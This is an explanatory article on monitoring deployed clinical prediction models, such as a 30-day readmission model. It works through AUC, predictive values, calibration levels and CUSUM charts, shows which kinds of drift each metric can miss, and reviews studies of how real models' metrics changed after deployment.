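# Average, subgroup and calibration metrics for monitoring deployed clinical models

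## What does it mean to monitor a deployed clinical model?

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have a later event, such as a stroke or a return to hospital. Its developers fit it to the records of past patients and validate it by checking its predictions on other patients. Once a hospital deploys the model, clinicians see its predictions while they decide on a patient's care. Post-deployment monitoring means comparing those predictions with what happens to patients afterwards, for as long as the model is in use, to detect any fall in performance.

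A model's performance can fall even if the model stays the same. Its predictions rest on correlations between recorded variables and outcomes, which hold only while the hospital keeps treating similar people in similar ways. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites an algorithm that predicted hospital admission from emergency department data. Its performance dropped after COVID-19 affected inputs it relied on, such as respiratory rate and mode of arrival. This is usually called drift, a change over time in patients, outcomes or data recording that may alter how well a model performs.

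### A model that predicts readmission

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. When a patient is ready to leave, the clinician sees the predicted risk and either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient with no extra follow-up. Suppose the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. By choosing that threshold, the hospital accepts up to four unnecessary appointments for each appointment with a patient who would otherwise have been readmitted.

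The follow-up visits make it harder to check the model later. If 30 of 100 flagged patients would be readmitted without follow-up, and follow-up prevents 10 of those readmissions, the records will show only 20. The model then looks worse than it is because clinicians acted on it. Feng and colleagues therefore define the model's standalone performance by what would happen under a given treatment option, and use causal methods to estimate it. The numerical examples below ignore this problem.

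### Ranking, flagging and calibration

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Take every pair made up of one patient who came back and one who did not:

AUC = pairs in which the patient who came back had the higher predicted risk / all such pairs

Suppose two patients with predicted risks of 40% and 20% come back, and three with risks of 30%, 10% and 5% do not. Pairing each patient who comes back with each who does not gives six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and one wrongly (20% against 30%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average. The AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing all five by ten would leave it at 0.83.

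Positive and negative predictive value (PPV and NPV) depend on the threshold. PPV is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and NPV the share of unflagged patients who do not:

PPV = true positives / all flagged patients

NPV = true negatives / all unflagged patients

If the model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and 60 of them are readmitted, the PPV is 0.30. If 80 of the other 800 are also readmitted, the NPV is 720/800, or 0.90. Flagging patients at random would give an NPV of about 0.86, only 0.04 lower, because 860 of the 1,000 patients are not readmitted.

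AUC, overall PPV and overall NPV are average metrics, single numbers that summarise performance over all monitored patients. The same formulas apply within a subgroup, a set of patients defined by recorded characteristics such as age or diagnosis.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. A calibration curve plots one against the other. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes a curve for readmission, in which an analyst sorts patients into ten groups by predicted risk and plots each group's average prediction against the share who were readmitted. If a group of 100 patients has an average predicted risk of 10% and 16 of them are readmitted, its point lies at (0.10, 0.16). A point above the diagonal, like this one, means the predictions were too low.

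Two numbers can stand in for the curve when data are scarce. Write p for the predicted risk and L = ln(p / (1 − p)) for its log-odds, then fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on L:

log-odds of readmission = a + b × L

The fitted b is the calibration slope. For the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and fits only a. Good calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. An intercept of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the actual odds are about twice the predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) has an actual risk of about 18% (odds of 2 to 9). A negative intercept means that the predictions run too high. A slope of 0.5 means that the predictions are too extreme at both ends. If they happen to be right at 20%, patients with a predicted risk of 50% return 33% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 6% return 11%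 of the time. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are not extreme enough.

Real models can be badly miscalibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63, so the predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme.

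A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.911, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its predictions implied. Recalibrating the risks did not change the AUC. At a threshold of 10%, the PPV fell from 0.716 to 0.614 because the corrected risks were higher and put more women above the threshold, while the NPV rose from 0.937 to 0.965. PPV can therefore fall when predictions improve, so monitoring it alone can be misleading.

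*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (2025) recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility and a plot of the predicted risks. This advice is for validation, when a team has a complete data set, whereas in monitoring the outcomes arrive a few at a time.

### How strict is "well calibrated"?

Calling a model "calibrated" can mean that it meets a weak requirement or a much stricter one. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) arranged these requirements in four levels, each including the ones below it.

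Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. A model that assigned 14% to every patient would pass in a hospital where 14% return, but it would not help choose whom to follow up. Weak calibration requires a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but these two numbers cannot describe a curve that bends. In one of the paper's simulations, a logistic model that left out a strong interaction between two predictors had a perfect intercept and slope on its own development data, while a flexible calibration curve deviated from the diagonal.

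By calibration, most people mean moderate calibration, which requires that 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% are readmitted, and likewise at every other level of risk. Strong calibration requires predicted and observed risk to match for every combination of the model's predictors. Suppose the readmission model includes whether a patient lives alone, and half of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% do. If 30% of those living alone are readmitted and 10% of the others, the group's overall rate is still 20%. The model can then be moderately calibrated, but it isn't strongly calibrated, because its risk estimate for the patients in this group who live alone is too low by a third.

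The authors nonetheless advise developers to aim for moderate calibration, partly because it guarantees that decisions based on the model do no net harm. Their yardstick is net benefit, which credits true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate set by the threshold t:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t / (1 − t)

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives and N is the number of patients. Under moderate calibration, a share p of the patients with predicted risk p have the event. Booking a visit for one of them therefore adds p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which simplifies to (p − t) / (1 − t). This is zero or positive for flagged patients and negative for the rest. Moderate calibration therefore guarantees that following the model does no worse than booking visits for everybody or for nobody, but weak calibration does not.

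Their other reason is that strong calibration is, in their word, "utopia". It requires a correctly specified model that includes every interaction and nonlinear effect, and predictors measured without error. It is also nearly impossible to confirm. Their simulated model had four predictors with three values each, which made 81 possible kinds of patient. In a sample of 100, many kinds appeared only once, so their observed event rate could only be 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the 81 points still did not fall on the diagonal of the calibration plot. They nearly did when each set had 10 million patients.

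That argument counts against strong calibration as a goal for developers, but less strongly against monitoring for it. A hospital only has to find evidence that some predictions are wrong by more than an agreed tolerance, not prove that every prediction is right. Finding one group of patients with errors that large is enough.

### Monitoring as a repeated hypothesis test

A readmission model will perform worse in some months even if nothing has changed. Feng and colleagues explain in their paper on quality improvement that hospital quality teams distinguish common-cause variation, the scatter that any system produces, from special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system itself. Telling them apart takes a statistical test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that all monitoring should use such tests, comparing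 data from before and after deployment to detect both changes in the patients and loss of performance.

The null hypothesis of the test is the monitoring criterion, a statement about performance that is supposed to stay true, such as "the NPV is at least 0.90". As outcomes come in, the hospital updates a number called the chart statistic and compares it with a control limit. The first time the statistic exceeds the limit, an alarm goes off and the hospital rejects the null hypothesis.

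How well a monitoring procedure works depends on its false alarm rate, power and detection delay. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm within a stated period while the criterion still holds. Power is the probability of an alarm within a stated period after the criterion has failed, and detection delay is the time, or the number of patients, between the failure and the alarm. The false alarm rate is harder to control than in a single study because the test is repeated. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the control limit has to allow for repeated testing.

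How often the hospital can check the model also depends on the metric. AUC can only be calculated for a group of patients, so each point on the chart needs a batch. With a metric that averages over individual patients, such as the mean squared error of the predictions, the hospital can update the chart one patient at a time.

### A CUSUM chart on ten patients

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a chart statistic, in 1954. It adds up departures from expected performance, so a series of small shortfalls can trigger an alarm. Surgical departments already use it to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes.

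Take the criterion that the NPV is at least 0.90, and follow ten unflagged patients who went home without a follow-up visit. Each patient who returns within 30 days adds 0.9 to the chart and each patient who stays out of hospital subtracts 0.1, the same increments that *CUSUM*, a paper on early feedback about performance in medical procedures, uses for a 90% success rate. At an NPV of exactly 0.90 the increments average zero. The statistic never drops below zero:

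new value = max(0, old value + increment)

Let the control limit be 2.0.

| Patient | Returned within 30 days? | Increment | Chart statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | No | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | No | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | No | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | No | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Yes | +0.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | No | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | No | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Yes | +0.9 | 2.2 (alarm) |

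The statistic has a floor at zero because nobody knows in advance when a change will happen. Without the floor, a year of good performance would build up a large negative total, and if the model then failed, the chart would not react until later increases had cancelled that total. With the floor, the statistic always equals the largest sum over any run of patients ending with the latest one, here the run that starts with patient 3.

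Ten patients are few enough to work out the error rates exactly. If the true NPV is 0.90, this chart gives a false alarm within ten patients about 7% of the time. If the NPV has fallen to 0.70, it gives an alarm about 60% of the time. Raising the limit to 3.0 cuts the false alarm rate to about 1%, but also cuts the chance of detecting the fall to about 32%. Every control limit involves this trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real changes. A hospital that charts thousands of patients needs a limit much higher than 2.0, which delays detection.

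Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) simulated the detection delay in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, using a CUSUM chart that checked calibration one prediction at a time. When predictions were well calibrated, the chart ran for 234 observations on average before a false alarm. When the actual odds were twice the predicted odds, it raised the alarm after an average of 37. They chose a fairly high false alarm rate to save computing time, so a chart meant for a hospital would take longer to raise both false and true alarms.

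### Two reasons to monitor

How much a delay matters depends on what the monitoring is for, and Feng and colleagues contrast two views. On the first, monitoring is repeated validation. The hospital approved the model based on a metric, often AUC or accuracy, and re-estimates that metric at intervals to see whether it has changed. On the second, the purpose is to limit the number of patients exposed to a faulty model.

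A hospital might discharge 1,000 patients a month and recompute its model's AUC every quarter, with each patient's outcome known 30 days after discharge. If the model fails on the first day of a quarter, the review of that quarter takes place after four months and about 4,000 discharges. A chart updated daily would also have its first complete outcomes after 30 days. If 300 patients' outcomes are then enough for an alarm, the alarm comes after about 39 days and 1,300 discharges.

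For someone who wants a good estimate of the AUC, the quarterly review is not obviously the worse choice, because more patients make the estimate more precise and estimation alone gives no reason to hurry. If the aim is to limit exposure, delay matters because each day more people go home because of a wrong prediction, some of them without a visit they needed. The second view therefore gives more weight to speed, and more still when an error can do greater harm.

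Monitoring also doesn't have to use the metric that was used for approval. Feng and colleagues describe AUC as easy to interpret but slow to reveal a change, and they compare criteria ranging from overall PPV and NPV to a ban on overconfident predictions in any subgroup. A model can violate a stricter criterion sooner, but it may also have violated that criterion for some small group from the start, in which case the alarm reveals an old fault rather than a decline. Either way, a quality assurance team has to find the cause and decide whether to repair the data feed, update the model or leave it alone. To decide, the team needs to know how much performance has been lost, and estimating that requires validation again.

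## Which failures can each metric miss?

Some failures don't change a metric at all, so a criterion based on that metric still holds no matter how many patients are followed. Other failures change the metric so little that it stays within any reasonable tolerance. Chance variation makes small changes even harder to detect, but the calculations below ignore it and use true values.

### A fall in the readmission rate

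Suppose a readmission model is well calibrated in a hospital where 20% of patients return within 30 days. The rate then falls to 10%, but the distribution of scores does not change among patients who return or among those who do not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls this a label shift and gives the seasonal rise and fall of flu as an example.

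The AUC cannot change, because each pair used to compute it takes one score from each of the two distributions, and neither distribution has changed. The sizes of the two groups do not affect it. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that sensitivity (the share of returning patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of other patients whom it does not flag) also stay the same at every threshold.

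The true risks do change. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, gives

odds of return for a patient with a given score = odds of return in the whole hospital × likelihood ratio of the score

The likelihood ratio for a score is its frequency among patients who are readmitted, divided by its frequency among those who are not. It depends only on the score distributions in these two groups, so it stays fixed when only the readmission rate changes. At a readmission rate of 20%, the hospital's odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, so the likelihood ratio is 0.429/0.25 = 1.71. At a rate of 10%, the hospital's odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. The patient's odds are now 0.111 × 1.71 = 0.190, which is a risk of 16%.

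Every patient's odds fall by the same factor, 0.111/0.25 = 0.444. Patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have an actual risk of 4.7%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% have an actual risk of 31%. The calibration intercept drops from 0 to ln 0.444 = −0.81, while the slope stays at 1. The hospital decided to book follow-up visits for patients with a risk of at least 20%, but an actual risk of 20% now corresponds to a predicted risk of 36%. Patients with predictions between 20% and 36% therefore get visits that the hospital did not intend to offer them.

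PPV and NPV move in opposite directions when the share of patients who return falls. Suppose the model flags 60% of the patients who return and 20% of the others. If 200 of 1,000 patients return, it flags 120 of them and 160 of the others, so its PPV is 0.43. If the number who return falls to 100, it flags 60 of them and 180 of the others, and its PPV drops to 0.25. NPV rises from 0.89 to 0.95, so someone tracking only NPV might think the model had improved.

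Few real changes leave both distributions exactly fixed. A discharge programme might prevent half of all readmissions at every level of risk. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 who would have returned then join the 800 who would have stayed out anyway. These 100 generally have higher scores than the 800, and the model has only a 50% chance of ranking a patient who returns above one of them. An AUC of 0.75 therefore drops modestly to 8/9 × 0.75 + 1/9 × 0.5 = 0.72, even though every prediction is now twice the true risk.

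A fault that keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk has no effect on the AUC. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives an extreme example in which a model assigns 0.52 to everyone who has the event and 0.51 to everyone else, and has a perfect AUC of 1. If a software fault doubled every patient's predicted odds, the readmission model would keep its AUC but flag everyone with a correct risk above 11%.

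Faults that scramble the order do lower the AUC. For a predictor with a normal distribution in each group, *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* gives an approximation:

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here m₁ and s₁² are the mean and variance of the predictor among patients with the outcome, m₀ and s₀² are those among the other patients, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the means are one unit apart and both variances are 1, the AUC is 0.76. If staff begin to record the predictor less carefully and the errors add 1 to each variance, the AUC falls to 0.69. A faulty instrument that adds the same amount to every reading changes neither the gap between the means nor the variances, so the AUC of this one-predictor model stays at 0.76 even though its predicted risks become inaccurate.

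### A decline in one subgroup

Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged patients belong to one subgroup, such as people with kidney disease. The PPV is 30% in every group at first, then halves to 15% in this one:

overall PPV = (900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 0.285

The overall PPV changes by the change in the subgroup's PPV multiplied by the subgroup's share of flagged patients. If the criterion tolerates a fall of two percentage points, the overall PPV still meets it, and any alarm would be false. The effect is even smaller for a subgroup that the model rarely flags. A subgroup with 20 of the 1,000 flagged patients would change the overall PPV by 0.3 percentage points.

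A slight improvement elsewhere can hide the decline completely. If the PPV among the other 900 patients rises from 30% to 31.7%, the overall figure stays at 30%. The overall PPV can also fall even if the PPV in every subgroup stays the same. If half of the flagged patients come from a ward with a PPV of 40% and half from a ward with a PPV of 20%, the overall PPV is 30%. It drops to 24% if the second ward's share grows to 80%.

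Dilution in the AUC works through pairs. Let the subgroup hold a tenth of the patients who return and a tenth of those who do not. Each pair used to compute the AUC then has one of four make-ups:

| Patient who returned | Patient who did not | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| In the subgroup | In the subgroup | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| In the subgroup | Outside it | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Outside it | In the subgroup | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
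| Outside it | Outside it | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

The overall AUC is the average of the four rates of correct ranking, weighted by these shares. If all four rates start at 0.80 and the rate within the subgroup falls to chance, 0.50, while the others stay the same, the overall AUC falls by 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003.

Usually the mixed pairs would suffer too. In a worse failure, the model gives patients in the subgroup scores drawn at random from those of the whole hospital. The two mixed rates then average 0.65, halfway between 0.80 and a coin toss, and the overall AUC is

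0.01 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.65 + 0.81 × 0.80 = 0.77

So a model that guesses for one patient in ten loses only 0.03 of its AUC.

The overall AUC falls much less when the model makes the same mistake for everyone in the subgroup. Suppose its predicted odds for these patients are half what they should be, so that someone with a predicted risk of 20% really has a risk of 33%. Patients in the subgroup who return now rank too low against outsiders who do not. If scores are normally distributed, the share of these pairs ranked correctly falls from 0.80 to about 0.67. But patients in the subgroup who do not return also rank lower, so the share of them ranked correctly below outsiders who do return rises from 0.80 to about 0.90. These effects nearly cancel, and the overall AUC only falls from 0.800 to 0.797. An AUC computed within the subgroup would not change, because the order of its patients stays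 the same, so the hospital would have to check calibration in the subgroup to find the fault.

### Errors that cancel in the calibration curve

An overall calibration curve has the same weakness, because each point averages over everyone with a similar predicted risk. For example, two districts might have equal numbers of patients, all with a predicted readmission risk of 20%, and an actual readmission rate of 20% in each. If a home-care provider then moves its nurses from one district to the other, readmissions might rise to 25% where the nurses left and fall to 15% where they arrived. The combined rate is still 20%, so the point on the curve stays at (0.20, 0.20).

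This is a form of concept drift, a term that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* uses for a change in how patients' characteristics relate to their outcomes. Here it doesn't change any overall metric, because the AUC, PPV, NPV and calibration intercept, slope and curve depend only on patients' scores and outcomes, and the share of patients who return at each score is the same as before. To find the change, somebody has to look at each district separately.

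The errors still affect care. If another group has a predicted risk of 18% and the same errors of five points either way, nobody in it gets a visit, although half of them have a true risk of 23%. This is the same kind of failure as in the strong-calibration example of patients who live alone, but it can appear in a model that did not have it at launch.

Measures that summarise calibration more coarsely than the calibration curve allow more overestimates and underestimates to cancel out. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (Van Dalen, 2026) describes a score that overestimates risks above 70% and underestimates those below 30%, yet predicts the right total number of events. Comparing total predicted and observed events would miss this problem, which a calibration slope below 1 would show.

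A model can also lose its ability to tell patients apart while staying perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk, and the model predicts both correctly, with an AUC of 0.73. Then the data feed that distinguishes the two groups fails, and the software gives everyone the average risk of 20%. Exactly 20% of patients return, so the calibration curve shrinks to a single point on the diagonal. The AUC drops to 0.50, counting ties as half, and the hospital books a visit for everyone or, with a slightly higher threshold, for no one. A histogram of the predicted risks would reveal this fault on the first day, before any outcomes are known.

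### When the AUC falls and the model is right

The AUC also depends on how much patients' true risks differ. For a model that gives every patient exactly the right risk, the relationship has a simple form. Let m be the average risk and D the average difference in risk between two randomly chosen patients:

AUC = 0.5 + D / (4m(1 − m))

If two patients have risks p and q, with p larger, the chance that only the first returns is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the second returns is q(1 − p). The model ranks the pair correctly in the first case and wrongly in the second, and the difference between the two chances is p − q. This difference averages D over all pairs of patients, and the chance that exactly one of the two returns averages 2m(1 − m). Among pairs in which exactly one patient returns, the share ranked correctly therefore exceeds the share ranked wrongly by D / (2m(1 − m)), and the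 AUC exceeds 0.5 by half that amount.

In the hospital with risks of 5% and 35%, m is 0.20 and D is 0.15, which gives the AUC of 0.73. Suppose the hospital starts sending its simplest cases to a day clinic and its sickest patients to a regional centre. Half of the remaining patients have a risk of 15% and half a risk of 25%, and the model still predicts these risks correctly. The average risk is still 0.20, but D falls to 0.05 and the AUC to 0.58. At the 20% threshold, the PPV falls from 0.35 to 0.25 and the NPV from 0.95 to 0.85, so the model would fail a criterion that the NPV be at least 0.90. Of these metrics, only the calibration curve is unaffected, staying on the diagonal because the predicted risks are correct.

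This is a covariate shift, in which the patients change but the link between their characteristics and outcomes stays the same. Van Dalen simulated its effect with 100,000 patients whose scores were exactly right. The AUC was 0.83 when risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100% and 0.72 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 50%. A bell-shaped distribution gave 0.67, which many researchers would label poor. A mortality score that uses age might therefore have an excellent AUC among people aged 19 to 80 and a poor one among people aged 70 to 80. Cook reports that in populations with an average ten-year risk of 10%, a perfectly calibrated model can reach an AUC of at most 0.63 if risks cluster near the average, and 0.76 if they are more spread out.

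Van Amsterdam argues that the causal direction of a prediction determines whether the AUC or calibration should change when the mix of patients changes. A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. A new mix of patients changes how common the causes are but not the risk for a given patient, so the AUC changes and calibration holds. A diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. A new mix of patients changes how common the disease is, so calibration changes and the AUC holds. The readmission model is mainly prognostic, so on this argument its hospital should expect the AUC to vary as patients change, and should investigate any change in calibration.

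The evidence for this theory covers AUC but not calibration. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models and compared each AUC with the one in the model's original publication. The variance of the relative change was 8.2 times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models.

Both guarantees also depend on strict conditions. The proof that a model stays calibrated when its patients change assumes strong calibration, which real models rarely reach. Without it, errors that cancelled out in the old mix of patients can stop cancelling in the new one. If 80% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% come from the district where 25% return, and the rest from the one where 15% return, the observed rate becomes 23%. The AUC's independence of prevalence can also fail. Cook points out that a test tends to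 be more sensitive in severe disease than in mild, so sensitivity changes if a hospital starts to see sicker patients.

### Is the AUC too coarse?

Feng and colleagues consider the AUC slow to reveal a change because it is relatively "coarse". They cite Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), who studied a different problem. *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* examines how to tell whether an extra predictor improves a model. It uses data on 3,264 people in the Framingham Heart Study, 183 of whom had a first coronary event during ten years of follow-up. HDL cholesterol was a strong predictor, yet adding it raised the AUC only from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant. Among the 183 people who had events, the new model correctly moved 29 into a higher risk category and incorrectly moved 7 into a lower one.

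Cook found the same pattern in 26,901 women. Adding HDL cholesterol raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.78, but about a third of the women with a ten-year risk between 5% and 20% changed risk category. Across all levels of risk, 1,920 women changed category, and the new estimate was closer to the observed rate for all but 6 of them. Cook's results also hint at what monitoring would show if a model lost a predictor. Removing systolic blood pressure, the strongest predictor after age, and refitting the model lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.76. A deployed model with a broken blood pressure feed would not be refitted, so it could do worse.

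This is partly because the AUC uses only ranks. Cook notes that misranking patients with risks of 1.0% and 1.1% lowers the AUC as much as misranking patients with risks of 5% and 20%, if both pairs are equally far apart in rank. Pencina and colleagues also note that the AUC equals the average sensitivity over all thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how many patients without the event have scores there. Most patients who are not readmitted have low scores, so the readmission model's AUC mostly reflects thresholds well below 20%, where the hospital makes no decisions.

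Pencina and colleagues wanted the AUC to remain the first criterion and suggested that a gain of 0.01 might still be meaningful. If so, the problem is partly that readers expect larger numbers. This argument is less helpful in monitoring, where a hospital needs many patients to distinguish a change of 0.01 from chance.

The measures proposed to replace the AUC also have problems. Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, warns that the net reclassification improvement, which Pencina and colleagues introduced, can show a gain from a marker that adds nothing, often because the models are poorly calibrated. This weakens the evidence from reclassification counts, but not the evidence from the comparison with observed event rates in Cook's earlier paper. That comparison is the better evidence that there can be real differences in predicted risk even when the AUC barely changes.

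A stronger defence of the AUC is that its insensitivity to prevalence can be useful. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* shows that, when equal numbers of people have and do not have the disease, the AUC is an upper limit on a test's expected accuracy at its best cut-off. Because the AUC measures ranking separately from the base rate, it helps to locate a fault. If readmissions halve and the AUC stays the same, the hospital can probably keep the model and correct its intercept. Ranking may also be all that matters. If a clinic gives its 20 weekly follow-up appointments to the patients at highest risk, it would choose the same people after the readmission rate halved. Van Amsterdam makes a similar point about triage in emergency departments.

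The readmission model, by contrast, uses a fixed threshold of 20% to turn predicted risks into decisions. The AUC is a poor choice as the only metric to monitor here, since it can stay constant while the actual risk of patients at the threshold changes. This does not establish that the AUC is also slow to reveal a decline, and neither Pencina and colleagues nor Cook measured how long a chart of it takes to do so.

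Researchers still report the AUC far more often than calibration. Van Dalen found 44 abstracts on validating two widely used cardiovascular scores. Of these, 96% gave the AUC and 22% gave numbers for calibration.

### Which changes move which metrics

The table assumes unlimited data, a threshold of 20% and a readmission model that was well calibrated before the change.

| Change | AUC | Overall PPV and NPV | Overall calibration | Calibration within subgroups |
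|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmissions fall from 20% to 10%, score distributions fixed (label shift) | No change | PPV falls, NPV rises | Intercept falls to −0.81 | Predictions too high in every subgroup |
| A software fault doubles all predicted odds | No change | PPV falls, NPV rises | Intercept falls to −0.69 | Predictions too high in every subgroup |
| Staff record a predictor less accurately | Falls | Both usually fall | Slope falls below 1 | Usually worsens |
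| Patients' risks become more alike, predictions stay correct (covariate shift) | Falls | Both can fall | No change | No change |
| Predicted odds are half what they should be in a tenth of patients | Falls from 0.800 to 0.797 | Change slightly | Changes slightly | Clear change in that subgroup |
| Scores become random in a tenth of patients | Falls from 0.80 to 0.77 | Both fall slightly | Slope falls slightly | Clear change in that subgroup |
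| Risk rises in one district and falls equally in another (concept drift) | No change | No change | No change | Changes if the subgroups are the districts |
| The model gives everyone the average risk | Falls to 0.50 | PPV falls to the readmission rate, nobody is left unflagged | No change | Changes if the subgroups differ in true risk |

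## What happened to these metrics in models already in use?

The calculations so far change one thing at a time, but several things change at once in a hospital, so only tracking real models can show which metrics tend to move. Few researchers have tracked models that clinicians were using. Most have run a model over old records, as if it had been in use at the time.

### Calibration usually moved before the AUC

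Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives each metric's value at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System and predicted outcome | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
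|---|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C: a diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D: adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

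A fall of 0.13 in a slope and a fall of 0.01 in an AUC are on different scales, so it is fairer to compare them after dividing each by its standard error, which can be estimated roughly from the published confidence intervals. In System A's first six months, the AUC fell by about one standard error, the slope by 3.5 and the intercept by almost six. Someone monitoring only the AUC would have had little reason to worry during that time, although calibration had clearly changed. In Systems B and C, the intercept also changed the most and the AUC the least, measured in standard errors.

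System D's results contradict the idea that ranking holds up while calibration slips. Its AUC fell the most of the four systems and its calibration slope fell the least. By the later period, the AUC was down by about five standard errors and the slope by three, so the slope gave the weaker signal. The intercept moved about as much as the AUC, so a hospital that tracked both the slope and the intercept would still have seen the problem.

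Kopanitsa links the falling slopes mainly to missing inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran. In System A, the standardised regression coefficient was −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. This fits the earlier example, in which staff record a predictor less accurately and both the AUC and the slope fall. The link is only an association, though, and each system had at most 24 months of data.

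The study has one author and comes from one organisation, and because the systems are anonymous, outsiders cannot check what changed around them. The study also does not report whether the slope was fixed at 1 when the intercept was fitted, so the size of the errors is unclear. If the slope was fixed, a predicted risk of 20% in System A's later period meant an actual risk of about 15%. If the two were fitted together, a prediction of 20% was nearly right (the actual risk was 21%), but a prediction of 10% was too low (the actual risk was 13%).

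Calibration has also drifted over much longer periods while AUC held steady. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven maintained their discrimination but increasingly overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

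Davis's thesis on the same work, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), reports a similar pattern for models of death within 30 days of admission and links the overprediction to falling event rates. A label shift would have roughly this effect, but it can't explain the results for System A, where the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* ran a model built on emergency triage data from 2016 and 2017 through the following six years. The model ranked patients slightly better in those years, with an average AUC of 0.875 compared with 0.860 in training, but it became much worse at predicting how many beds they would need. Its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

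A model's AUC can decline over long periods. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study that tracked the AUC, accuracy, precision and recall of models predicting in-hospital death, using 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. The models stayed useful for over a year and then gradually declined.

### Drift without a fall in performance

In the spring of 2020, chest X-rays changed in ways obvious to radiologists, as a pattern typical of COVID-19 became common and fewer people came in with other diseases. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The model in the study looked for 14 findings, and its average AUC across them was stable through the first wave. But a statistical test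 that compared new images and model outputs with older ones detected the change after a delay, without needing any diagnoses.

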